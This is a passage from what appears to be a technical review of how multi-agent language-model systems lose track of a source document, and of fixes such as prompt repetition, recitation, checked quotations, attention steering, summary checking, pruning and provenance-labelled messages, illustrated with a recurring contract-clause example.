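Of the four stages, integration was the best predictor of how much a pair lost. On spatial puzzles, one obvious reason is that a single missed wall can spoil every later move. The overlap between failures offers another explanation. Two thirds of failed conversations lacked at least two stages, and those that lacked integration always lacked another stage too. Missing integration would therefore predict failure well even if it did little harm itself.

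Sun and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction for each stage to the agents' prompts, then leaving out one instruction at a time. The table shows how much of the collaboration tax each version of the prompts recovered, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Instructions | Tax recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| All four | 38.3 ± 14.1 |
| Without grounding | 27.7 ± 15.1 |
| Without querying | 18.4 ± 13.4 |
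| Without integration | 36.3 ± 13.5 |
| Without re-derivation | 9.9 ± 13.4 |

Leaving out the instruction for integration, the best predictor, made almost no difference. Most of the benefit disappeared without the instruction for re-derivation, even though re-derivation had added essentially nothing to the predictions once integration was known. A developer who kept only the instructions for the most predictive behaviors could easily have dropped the most useful instruction.

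Integration may still be important. The trial changed what agents were told to do, and the remaining instructions may have produced the missing behavior anyway. For example, an agent can't recompute a route through the whole maze without putting both halves together, so telling it to re-derive the route may also lead it to integrate. The intervals are also wide, and the best instruction to omit differed by type of puzzle.

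### Accounts of working systems

Pitre and colleagues' corpus leaves out long-running agents that work mainly through files, memory and tools, and Sun and colleagues used generated puzzles. Developers' accounts come from more realistic work, but they tend to report overall performance. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a feature in which several Claude agents search the web and a user's documents. ZenML's summary, *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*, reports that a team of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research tasks. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance.

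The account persuaded the software developer Simon Willison (2025) that multi-agent systems can be useful. He had doubted that running several prompts in parallel was worth the trouble when one good prompt could usually do the job. The results are good evidence that such a team can be worth its cost on broad searches, but weak evidence about how faithfully it reports any one source, because a team that consults fifty pages and drops an important condition from two of them could still beat an agent that consults ten.

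Such omissions are hard to count outside a benchmark because there is often no answer key to separate failed runs from successful ones. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists losing track of the task over longer contexts among the known weaknesses of language-model agents. The report also explains why some of these failures stay hidden. Software errors tend to surface quickly because a program can test the result, but a qualified practitioner has to assess legal work. In the contract example, the agents' run would have looked successful until the client tried to leave.

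## Trials of returning agents to the artifact

When agents lose track of an artifact, the obvious remedy is to send them back to it before they answer, which is called re-grounding. Developers can repeat the text near the end of the prompt, have the agent recite the relevant passages, require quotations that a program checks against the text, or change the model's internal processing so that chosen passages get more attention. The table shows what each method could fix in principle.

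| Operation | Artifact absent | Poorly used | Overruled by peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing the text again | Yes, if the software still has it | Yes | Little |
| Reciting passages | No | Yes | Only if the agent then answers without the peers' messages |
| Checked quotations | No, but they expose invented text | Partly | Only if readers trust the quotation over the claim |
| Raising attention | No | Yes | Depends on whether the source or the messages get the boost |

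Most of the trials test only the repair of poor use, often with one model and no peers.

### Placing the text again near the end

A second copy of clause 14 after the discussion lets the model read the clause with the dispute already in view.

The simplest version sends the whole prompt twice. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. When the models answered without reasoning, repetition significantly raised accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly lowered it. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length didn't help, so the gain came from the second copy, not the added length. On a task designed to show the method's strengths, picking the 25th name from a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%.

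The benefit mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because models often begin their reasoning by restating the request. The threshold for a win or a loss was lenient (p < 0.1), so about three of the 28 comparisons could cross it by chance. Agents that reason probably gain little from a second copy of a short prompt. This may not apply to long transcripts, since a second copy did help with the math problems buried in long prompts described earlier.

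In the contract example, each of the three agents answers eight times. If they all read the contract and every earlier round, their prompts total about 222,000 tokens. Repeating the whole contract in each prompt would add 96,000 tokens, while repeating just clause 14 would add about 1,400. By the dilution arithmetic, repeating the clause lowers the score advantage it needs after eight rounds only from about 5.6 to 4.9. Any larger benefit would have to come from the copy's position or from the model reading it after the dispute.

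Someone also has to know that clause 14 is the one to copy. *PARTREP* (2026) automates the choice by learning which tokens to repeat. In Qwen2.5-3B, repeating the whole prompt raised average accuracy by just over 1.6 points, and repeating a small part of it raised accuracy nearly as much. Repeating more of the source doesn't always help, since full repetition lowered the scores of two of the three models tested on the MMLU exam questions, by 1.1 and 2.2 points.

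### Reciting the evidence before solving

Du and colleagues found that long inputs hurt models' performance even when the models could recite the evidence, so they tried a method based on recitation. The model first recites the relevant passages from the long prompt. The software then starts a new prompt containing only those passages and the question, and the model solves the problem from that prompt.

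This method raised Mistral-7B's score on school math problems from 35.5% to 66.7% when the original prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays. It also raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% when the prompt included no essays, so shortening the input probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

GPT-4o gained less from recitation when tested on two sets of questions from the long-context benchmark RULER. On questions that require combining passages, recitation added 2 to 4 points at every length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with the largest gain at 32,000 (from 68.4% to 72.4%). On single-passage questions, it added 2.6 points at 8,000 tokens and nothing at 128,000. If the only benefit were a shorter input, the gains should have been largest on the longest prompts. The model may also reason better once it has picked out its evidence, or it may pick the wrong passages more often in very long texts.

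The method depends on the agent reciting the right passages. Du and colleagues left out the RULER results for open models because failed retrieval pushed their scores below the baseline. An agent may have used a contract's one-year condition poorly when it was buried in a long conversation, but the condition was still there. If the agent recites only "the buyer may terminate on 90 days' notice" and leaves out the condition after the comma, the fresh prompt won't contain it, and the agent can't recover it by reasoning.

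A fresh prompt would also remove the peers' messages, including any valid corrections. That might prevent overruling, but this trial had no peers and so couldn't test it. Reciting with the messages still in the prompt would probably help less, since some models that Gong and colleagues tested cited the right evidence and then followed the peer anyway.

### Quotations that a program can check

Matching a quotation against a source takes no model call, so it adds little overhead beyond the tokens of the quotation. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) suggests that the check would rarely find an invented quotation. For a benchmark built from group conversations, a model proposed 22,843 facts, each with a supporting passage from an earlier message. The program rejected 154 of them, or 0.7%, because the passage didn't match the message. A harder problem was that an earlier message could contain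 the right words without establishing the same fact, so the pipeline flagged such matches.

Developers can build the same check into a debate. In the prompts from *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), debaters put quotations inside special markers, which can change to show that a quotation is verified. The prompt also tells debaters that verified quotations are among the judge's priorities. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) goes further by answering questions about research papers with passages extracted from them. This prevents the system from rewording a source, though it may still pick the wrong passage.

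An exact match also doesn't show that a quotation is complete. "The buyer may terminate on 90 days' notice" could be copied word for word from clause 14 and pass the check, but still lead the client to the same wrong conclusion. Requiring agents to quote whole clauses would use a few more tokens but catch this case. An agent could still misread the clause it quotes, but the other agents could read the original words, which they may not otherwise see in a relay.

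### Checking claims without seeing the answer

A checker that has read an answer may be inclined to confirm it. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method designed to avoid this, in which one model plays three roles. The Solver answers a question from a set of documents, and the Proposer breaks the answer into small questions with short answers. The Checker then answers those questions from the documents without seeing the Solver's answer. If any of the Checker's answers differs from the Solver's, the training penalizes the whole response.

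Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 55% to 75% on two tests of faithfulness to documents. On FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a source document fully supports a response, the score rose from 57% to between 80% and 85%, depending on the training questions. Accuracy on questions that require combining several passages also rose, from 19.3% to 35.7%, which suggests that the model did not improve its faithfulness scores just by making fewer claims.

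These figures are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues chose which version of the model to report by its average score on the same benchmarks they used for evaluation. Their main ablations vary the reward and which roles the training updates, but not whether the Checker sees the answer, so they don't show how much separating the Checker from the answer contributes.

The design draws its questions from the answer, so a condition that the answer omits may never come up. For the contract, the Proposer might generate a question about how much notice the buyer must give. The Solver and the Checker would both output 90 days, and the answer would pass. The implementation gives priority to numbers, which are correct in this case.

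### Going back to the source in every round

Some debate systems let agents search for evidence as they argue. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), one debater searches a fixed collection of documents and the other searches the web. If they can't agree, a judge receives the original claim, the whole debate, and the evidence retrieved in each round, and can therefore compare what the debaters wrote with what they found.

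*MAD-Fact* (2025) compares three rules for when agents search. Agents may search whenever they are unsure in the first round, they must all search before that round, or they must search before the second round only if the first ended in disagreement. The last rule avoids needless searches, but it can miss errors that no agent disputes. In the contract example, no agent disputes the first agent's version of clause 14, so none would have to open the contract again.

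Pitre and colleagues found a large benefit from retrieval, which shows the value of supplying a document missing from the prompt. The result is weak evidence of how much agents gain from rereading a document that is already there.

*ReasModel* (2026) addresses the artifact's absence at handoffs between agents. Its agents build mathematical models and pass one another files instead of full records of their reasoning, because later agents tended to mistake tentative ideas in those records for decisions. The execution software attaches a note to each data file or figure, identifying the program and inputs that produced it. The next agent can then open the right file instead of relying on another agent's description. For figures, however, the note also includes insights read from the image, so it could still contain a misreading.

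### Raising attention to selected messages

AGENT-RADAR, which Zhang and colleagues built for multi-agent conversations, keeps the whole transcript and boosts the influence of selected sentences. Before an agent answers, the software scores every sentence in the earlier messages:

$$\text{score} = 0.92^{\,d-1} \times 0.92^{\,a} \times \cos(s, q)$$

Here *d* is the number of links between the writer and the reader in the communication network, and *a* is the message's age in rounds, starting at 0 for the previous round. The last factor is the similarity in meaning between the sentence *s* and the agent's current query *q*. Sentences that score at least 0.65 get the boost.

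The score depends on topic, distance and age, but not accuracy, so an inaccurate sentence can get a boost when a correct quotation does not. Suppose an agent two links away quoted clause 14 correctly in a message with an age of 2, and the similarity is 0.80. The quotation scores 0.92 × 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.63, and gets no boost. If a direct neighbor has just written, inaccurately, that the buyer may terminate at any time, that sentence scores 0.70 with a similarity of only 0.70, and gets the boost. By the eighth round, no sentence from the first can qualify, even with perfect similarity, because 0.92 to the sixth power is 0.61.

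Whether the source is protected depends on how it reaches the agent. The current query always gets the boost, with no scoring or decay, so a contract included in the query doesn't have to compete with other text. However, the boost covers all 4,000 tokens without singling out clause 14. A passage that arrives in another agent's message competes with the rest of the transcript and loses weight as it ages.

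The main tests used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three popular systems. GPTSwarm and AutoGen ran with five agents for two rounds, and the debate system ran for three rounds. The first three columns show F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the reference answer, and the last two show accuracy.

| System | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75.1 | 71.1 | 35.5 | 80.6 | 60.2 |
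| GPTSwarm | 72.6 | 73.5 | 26.9 | 81.8 | 64.2 |
| GPTSwarm + AGENT-RADAR | 80.8 | 80.8 | 39.7 | 88.8 | 69.4 |
| AutoGen | 79.6 | 81.0 | 39.9 | 81.0 | 68.4 |
| AutoGen + AGENT-RADAR | 84.3 | 85.5 | 44.1 | 90.0 | 70.8 |
| Debate | 75.3 | 70.3 | 35.0 | 86.4 | 67.6 |
| Debate + AGENT-RADAR | 77.4 | 75.7 | 38.3 | 88.0 | 70.0 |

Scores rose in every case. The largest gain, 12.9 points for GPTSwarm on MuSiQue, is the least convincing because GPTSwarm had scored well below a single agent there, and because Zhang and colleagues had used MuSiQue to choose the decay rates and the threshold. Gains were 1.6 to 9.0 points on the other benchmarks, and 1.4 to 3.5 points in debates with the larger Qwen3-32B on the three benchmarks tested.

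One ablation added the selected sentences to the prompt again without boosting the model's attention to them. GPTSwarm then scored 35.3 on MuSiQue, 81.4 on MATH-500 and 63.2 on MMLU-Pro. Only the MuSiQue score was better than GPTSwarm's alone, so the boost seems to matter. But no version boosted only the query, so some of the gain may come from keeping the task statement prominent.

The ablations of the decay terms are harder to interpret. Removing the decay for age lowered the MuSiQue score from 39.7 to 32.8. But by the published formula, this term should have no effect in a two-round conversation, because every earlier message has an age of 0. Removing only the decay for distance should then give the same score as removing both terms, but the first gave 28.4 and the second 34.0. Either the software counts individual turns instead of rounds, or scores vary by several points from run to run.

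AGENT-RADAR increased the time per task from 969 to 1,197 seconds. It doesn't shorten the prompt, and it needs a model that the developer can run with a steering tool. ViF, described earlier, steers attention in a similar way for images but requires training.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) presents QGPM, a method that matches the problem more closely for a long document. It changes the position encoding so that the model treats the sentences most relevant to a question as if they were closer to it, without moving or deleting any text. The method requires an extra pass over the prompt, and it raised average accuracy on five tests by 2.4 to 8.9 points in four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the gain was in finding information. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 28.5% to 46.1% on questions that share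 few words with the evidence, but only from 79.6% to 80.4% on ordinary single-passage questions. These tests had no agents, and the most relevant sentence in a transcript could just as well be another agent's mistake.

### Repairing a debate that has started to drift

Becker and colleagues intervened only when a debate got worse, rather than before every answer. When DRIFTJudge, the detector described earlier, detects a decline, the software either regenerates the round once or has the DRIFTPolicy agent give feedback on faults such as circular discussion or poor instruction following. Neither repair makes the agents reread the source, which is already in every prompt.

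The paper's headline result is that DRIFTPolicy mitigated 31% of drift cases, but the averages over three runs on MMLU-Pro show a smaller effect. Out of 373 debates, an average of 49.0 drifted without a repair, 39.7 with DRIFTPolicy (a 19% reduction) and 35.7 with regeneration (a 27% reduction). The researchers also used the reference answers to detect drift in this test, and a working system wouldn't have those answers. Regenerating a round only when a right answer has just turned wrong can hardly do harm, and it would help even if the discussion itself didn't improve.

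A second claim is that accuracy improved by up to 3.6 points for weaker models. This figure measures a smaller decline between rounds 1 and 7, not a better final accuracy. The test did use DRIFTJudge, despite its many false alarms. Qwen2-7B lost 3.66 points without a repair and reportedly 0.08 with DRIFTPolicy. But the paper's accuracy figures for DRIFTPolicy, 40.21% in round 1 and 39.41% in round 7, give a loss of 0.80 points, so the 0.08 is probably a misplaced decimal. Final accuracy without a repair was 39.23%, practically the same as with DRIFTPolicy.

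Llama-3.1-70B finished higher with DRIFTPolicy, at 60.1% compared with 55.7% without it. About 3.0 points of that 4.5-point difference were already present in round 1, when there was no earlier round to compare against. When agents edited a shared draft instead of voting, DRIFTPolicy increased Llama's decline from 2.2 to 4.1 points. The judge and DRIFTPolicy together added 8.5% to computing time, and the judge with regeneration added 17%.

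### Influence that remains after agents return to the evidence

An agent can return to the source and still be influenced by another agent's judgment. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), one agent in a chain read ten comments on a case, which shifted its assessment. Later agents had the case evidence but not the comments, and they returned to their own reading of the evidence. About half of the shift still remained after two handoffs, because it was passed on in the written reasons of the agent that had read the comments.

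The study recommends marking which parts of a handoff the source supports and letting each agent weigh the evidence before it sees earlier evaluations. Checking quotations alone would have missed most of the comments' influence on the exposed agent. Only 4.9% of its written reasons repeated a claim from the comments, and its assessments shifted even when its reasons repeated none.

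## Trials of summarizing and pruning the transcript

Developers can also keep the artifact unchanged and shorten the rest of the transcript. Compaction replaces earlier context with a model-written summary, and pruning removes messages or whole agents. Most trials of compaction involve a single long-running agent, so only some of their results apply to conversations among several agents.

### How compaction works

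The software compacts the context when it nears a limit. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) describes a typical design with a budget of 80,000 tokens. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, the software asks the model to summarize the goal, the work so far, any unresolved errors and the likely next steps. It then builds a new context from the system prompt, the summary and the agent's two latest steps, kept word for word. The next compaction summarizes that summary along with everything since, so a detail left out of one summary is usually lost for good.

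Designs differ in whether they keep the original task. The one above keeps the general system prompt but not the user's request, which remains only if the summary restates it. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) keeps the task instruction word for word. If the user pasted a contract into the first message, the first design would drop it and *RECAP* would keep it.

Whether the software keeps the original contract matters more than the length of the summary. After eight rounds, the contract in the running example gets 25% of the attention if every token has equal weight. If the software keeps the contract and the last round but replaces the first seven rounds with a 1,000-token summary, the contract's share rises to 62%. If it summarizes the contract too, the agents have only a paraphrase of it.

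That paraphrase would be short. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) measured summaries by four open models, from Llama-3.1-8B to gpt-oss-120B. The summaries averaged 981 tokens for inputs of about 2,000 tokens, and only 3,015 for inputs 48 times as long. For inputs of 16,000 tokens, the size of the contract plus eight rounds, they averaged about 2,100 tokens, roughly half the length of the contract alone. On long inputs, asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one made little difference.

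The summaries also varied in length and content from run to run. When Cim and colleagues had each model summarize the same 96,000 tokens ten times, the standard deviation of the length was 43% to 172% of the mean. Three agents that each summarize the same conversation could therefore continue from quite different records of it.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that compression first discards exact numbers and exceptions to general rules, which would include the one-year condition.

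### Plans and guesses in the summary

A summary can also contain things that nobody established. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected the compaction prompts of widely used agent systems and found that 21 of 29 call for decisions or next steps. The model writing the summary has to plan as well as report, and the agent that continues from the summary can't tell the plan from the record.

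The analysis covered 667 summaries from OpenClaw, a popular system, running GPT-5.6 Luna on everyday tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld). A judge model called Jev looked for a source for each summary entry, either in what the apps had returned or in the previous summary.

| Section of the summary | Entries | No source found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4 |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1 |
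| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0 |
| Pending work | 2,600 | 67.7 |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1 |

The 67.7% of pending-work entries counted as unsupported were not necessarily invented. The user's own instruction didn't count as a source, so an entry that correctly restated it could still count as unsupported. Jev also missed some sources, so the percentages are upper bounds. In an accuracy check, entries without a source were right almost as often as entries with one (90.6% and 92.2%).

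Some of the wrong entries led to failures. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. Of those entries, 22 had no support in the environment's outputs, 3 contradicted the outputs and 4 were supported. In one task, the user asked the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as a to-do to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including those the friend hadn't asked for. The count covers only failed runs, and agents that succeed presumably follow summary entries too, so it doesn't measure how much these entries raise the risk of failure.

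Min and Chen's remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, checks the summary before the agent receives it. The software splits the summary into entries and retrieves related passages from the environment's outputs. Jev then estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary. The software deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. It repeats the check at every compaction because each new summary adds about four unsupported decisions or to-dos.

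The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents solved in all three runs.

| Agent and benchmark | Full history | Summaries | Checked summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AppWorld | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| MiniMax-M3, AppWorld | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OfficeBench | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| MiniMax-M3, OfficeBench | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

The check helped in every setting, but keeping the full history still worked better in three of the four. These histories peaked at 7,000 to 14,000 tokens on average, which current models handle easily, so there was little dilution to fix and the tests mainly measured the harm from summarizing. The results also depended on which model did the judging. When the model that wrote the summary judged its own entries, the results in three settings were worse than with no check.

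With several agents, the check would help only if it used the right source. If peer messages count as sources, "the buyer may terminate at any time" would pass, because the first agent wrote it. The software would have to compare entries with the contract itself. The previous summary is also a weak source, because a false entry that passes once would have support from then on.

A summary can also lead an agent to treat another agent's words as its own. The software in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) introduces a summary as "written by you before a context reset". Batra and colleagues found that text influenced a model much more when it was labeled as the model's own than when it was labeled as a peer's. An agent might therefore give more weight to another agent's mistake after repeating it in its own summary.

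### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Source-Judged Compaction only deletes, so it can't restore a missing condition. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that omissions accounted for roughly 90% of compaction failures in its coding and web-search tasks. In one case, the summary kept two of three candidate answers and dropped the correct one.

Slipstream lets the agent continue with its full context while another process writes the summary. During that time the agent completes about two more steps in web searches and about four in coding tasks. A judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts the agent used in those steps and whether it supports the same plan. If not, the software repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

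Across two open models and three trigger points per benchmark, success rates were 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary compaction. The judge seems to be responsible for the improvement, because in coding tests with Qwen3.5-9B, a version that wrote summaries in parallel but accepted all of them did about as well as ordinary compaction. However, the coding tests triggered compaction at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, which gave summaries many more chances to do harm than in most working systems.

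Checking a summary against the agent's next few steps is a good test for facts the agent needs soon. In the contract review, an agent might work on delivery dates during those steps, which would not show the judge that the summary had lost the condition in clause 14. The judge also compares the summary with the agent's behavior rather than with the artifact, so if the agent already relies on the first agent's version of the clause, a summary that repeats that version passes.

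### Training models to summarize

Li and colleagues first showed that the choice of summarizer affects how often a coding model succeeds. With GLM-4.7-Flash doing the coding, changing only the model that wrote the summaries raised the success rate from 49.0% to 55.5% on 200 software tasks. They then trained models on the whole process, rewarding both the summaries and the actions when the task succeeded. The developers of the open model GLM-5.2 have since used this method.

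The larger model in the study, GLM-4.5-Air, improved from 59.8% to 66.4% on the software tasks. Training on compacted histories without rewarding the summaries reached 64.5%, so rewarding them added only about 2 points. On a set of command-line tasks, scores rose from 21.3% to 26.2%, but nearly all of that gain depended on rewarding the summaries. The rewarded summaries grew longer and more detailed during training, while the unrewarded ones became shorter.

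Success at the end of a long task is a vague signal about any one summary. RECAP therefore adds a second goal, that the agent should behave after compaction as it would have with the full history. For a history $h$ and its compacted version $\tilde{h}$, the training penalizes

$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{h}, s_i)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h, s_i)\bigr)\right]$$

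Here $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token, $s_i$ is the text since the compaction, and the KL divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B, this added 4.6 points on web research and 4.3 on software tasks compared with training on task success alone.

The full history is a sensible standard for a summary when one agent has worked carefully, but in a debate it may be what led the agent away from the artifact. If the transcript has already persuaded the agent that the buyer can leave at any time, RECAP's objective favors a summary that preserves that belief.

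### A chain of eight agents with short notes

The study closest to a multi-agent handoff is *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* by Liu (2026). It used 56 small text games with hidden rules, each scored from 0 to 5. Eight agents played in a chain. Each received a note of at most 300 characters from the previous player, played once, and wrote a note for the next. For comparison, a single agent played eight times and kept its whole history. A 300-character note could be enough to play well, since agents given one written by the game's designer scored at least 4.6 on average.

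All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. The loss ranged from 19% of the single agent's gain from experience for gpt-6-astra to 48% for gpt-5.6-luna. The eighth agent in a chain did about as well as the single agent on its third or fourth attempt.

To find the cause, Liu added two more chains. In one, each writer could read the record of every earlier game but still had only 300 characters for the note. In the other, each new agent received the full record instead of a note. Comparing the conditions splits the loss into three parts, shown here in points for the ten games where each model's loss was largest.

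| Part of the loss | gpt-6-astra | gpt-6.1-sol | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing each note from the last note | 1.08 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Condensing the full record once | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Changing the agent | −0.49 | −0.05 | 0.30 |

In the games with the largest losses, letting the writer read the record recovered 82% and 70% of the loss for the two stronger models. Choosing these games may exaggerate the recovery, since it favors games in which the original chain happened to do badly. Across all 56 games, gpt-6.1-sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or 61%.

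More specific instructions for writing the note made little difference. Asking gpt-6.1-sol to list what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open gave a score of 1.57, compared with 1.65 for the plain request. Making the note five times as long raised the score to 3.83.

The agents were fairly good at passing on what they received, like the strong model in Zeng's relay. When gpt-6.1-sol stated a rule correctly in one note, the rule was also correct in the next note 89% of the time. But when a rule was missing, it appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Liu attributes this to some rules being visible only across several games. A writer who doesn't yet know which observations matter leaves them out, so no later agent can combine them.

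Agents reviewing a contract can avoid much of this loss by rereading the contract, which states the rules. They could still lose conclusions that depend on several parts of the discussion. For example, the agent that reads clause 14 may see no reason to note the one-year condition until another agent calculates the cost of leaving early. A system should therefore keep the full transcript outside the agents' contexts and write each new summary from it, not from the previous summary.

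### Pruning agents and messages

Pruning removes some messages and leaves the rest in their original words. *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced AgentPrune, which treats the conversation as a network with a link for each message that one agent passes to another, within a round or between rounds. It learns a weight for each link from a small number of practice questions, removes the links with the lowest weights once, and uses the reduced network for every new question. Each agent still receives the full question. AgentPrune cut existing systems' token use by 28% to 73%.

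AgentDropout (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also removes the least connected agents from each round. It used 21.6% fewer prompt tokens than earlier methods and scored 1.14 points higher on average.

More recent tests suggest that the choice of what to remove matters less than these results imply. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five methods the same models, prompts and starting networks, and compared each with random pruning of the same amount. AgentPrune raised accuracy by 0.70 points, and random pruning raised it by 0.52. AgentDropout raised it by 0.53, and random pruning by 0.67. Repeated runs differed by 0.6 to 2.1 points, so neither difference means much. Only DAGP, which adapts the pruning to each question, clearly beat random pruning on average, with a gain of 1.29 points compared with 0.08. All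 the models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones might behave differently.

Fewer links don't guarantee a shorter context either. In the same tests, AgentPrune increased the number of prompt tokens because it added a final agent that received all the other agents' messages. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports another test, in which an edge-pruning budget of 50% saved only 2.2% of tokens. Newer methods also score higher. *GoAgent* (2026) lists averages on six benchmarks of 88.1 for AgentPrune, 88.5 for AgentDropout, and 92.6 for ARG-Designer, which generates a network instead of trimming one.

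These benchmarks consist mostly of short questions, which every agent has in full, so they are a poor test of whether pruning protects a long artifact. Park and colleagues got a far larger effect from deleting messages, but they already knew which agents held no needed facts. AgentPrune removes a link for all questions, regardless of what its messages contain, so it can't pick out the message that misquotes clause 14 and might cut off the one agent that quotes the clause correctly.

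### Summarizing the conversation while keeping the artifact

Given the dilution arithmetic, a natural rule is to summarize the conversation freely but keep the artifact word for word or where agents can retrieve it. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes a system with a similar rule, which manages tool results separately and summarizes only the rest of the conversation.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of the rule. Single agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs or trained small models, and their work stayed on disk. The researchers triggered compaction, which summarizes the conversation, at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, even though the OpenAI models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold. The score for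 GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the research papers.

It did remove rules. The agents that rebuilt programs had three restrictions, including a ban on using the internet, and these appeared only in the first message. On average, 0.9 of the three were missing from the first summary, 1.9 from the tenth and 2.7 from the thirtieth, even though the compaction prompt asked for constraints. The models differed greatly. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7 per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5. (Some agents broke the rules, but they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.)

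In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' requirements for what to build, 36% of their instructions on how to work and 37% of their instructions on what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues link this difference to an agent's ability to recover requirements from its own files on disk. But these figures measure what the summaries contained, not what agents later recovered. Salle and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that models write down what they need to continue the work but leave out what they need to do it correctly. They report that an earlier study, *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), found that only about 17% of user constraints survived.

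The rule should therefore define the artifact more broadly, to include the client's instruction to "flag anything that limits our right to leave" as well as the contract. The software should carry both forward unchanged.

Keeping the history retrievable also doesn't guarantee better results. In one version, the software saved the complete history to a file before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary. No model did measurably better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The summaries may have lost little that the agents needed, or the agents may not have opened the file. Agents in the overclaiming study left required files unread in most runs, so developers shouldn't assume that agents will read a saved history.

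A complete artifact does not necessarily protect agents from a bad summary either. *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction* (2026) compares agents that have only a note with agents that have the source, or both, and treats the runs with the source as upper bounds. This assumes that agents follow the source when it conflicts with the note. But Gong and colleagues found that agents sometimes follow a peer against the evidence in their own prompts. A summary that misstates the termination terms could mislead them in the same way, even with clause 14 a few thousand tokens above it.

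## Trials of structured protocols for messages and turns

Some researchers change the rules of the conversation. A protocol can set what a message must contain, who reads it and when, and which points the agents may debate.

### Messages that carry their source

In an ordinary transcript, quotations, inferences and hearsay all look like the same kind of prose. A provenance-carrying message attaches to each claim its location in the artifact and its status, which is quoted, inferred or taken from a peer. In the contract case, the first agent would have to send something like this:

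| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The buyer may terminate on 90 days' notice at any time |
| Location | Clause 14 |
| Status | Inferred |

The status now shows the second agent that the claim interprets clause 14 rather than quoting it. If that agent repeats the claim without opening the contract, the status becomes "taken from a peer". If a third agent then received the claim from both, the statuses would show that only one of them had read the clause.

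*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) defines a test of whether agents preserve such labels along a chain. An output passes if it is valid JSON containing a claim, keeps the status, source and evidence the agent received, and has a record of earlier handoffs that matches the agent's place in the chain. The preservation rate is the share of claims that pass at a single stage, so a rate of 90% at each of three stages could mean that anywhere from 70% of claims (if different ones failed each time) to 90% (if the same ones did) kept their labels throughout.

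This test accepts any claim text that isn't empty, so an agent could keep every label and still change the claim. A separate measure compares a later version with the original claim in the chain and counts the two as equivalent only if each implies the other. This would catch an agent that drops "only after the first year", because the shorter version doesn't imply that condition. But if the original claim already misstates the contract, a faithful copy passes both tests.

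Even a citation to the correct location may not support the claim. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes relevance from support, and clause 14, for example, is highly relevant to a sentence that it contradicts. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents with long-term memory. A cryptographic signature can establish who wrote a message, but not that the writer was honest, accurate or independent of other sources.

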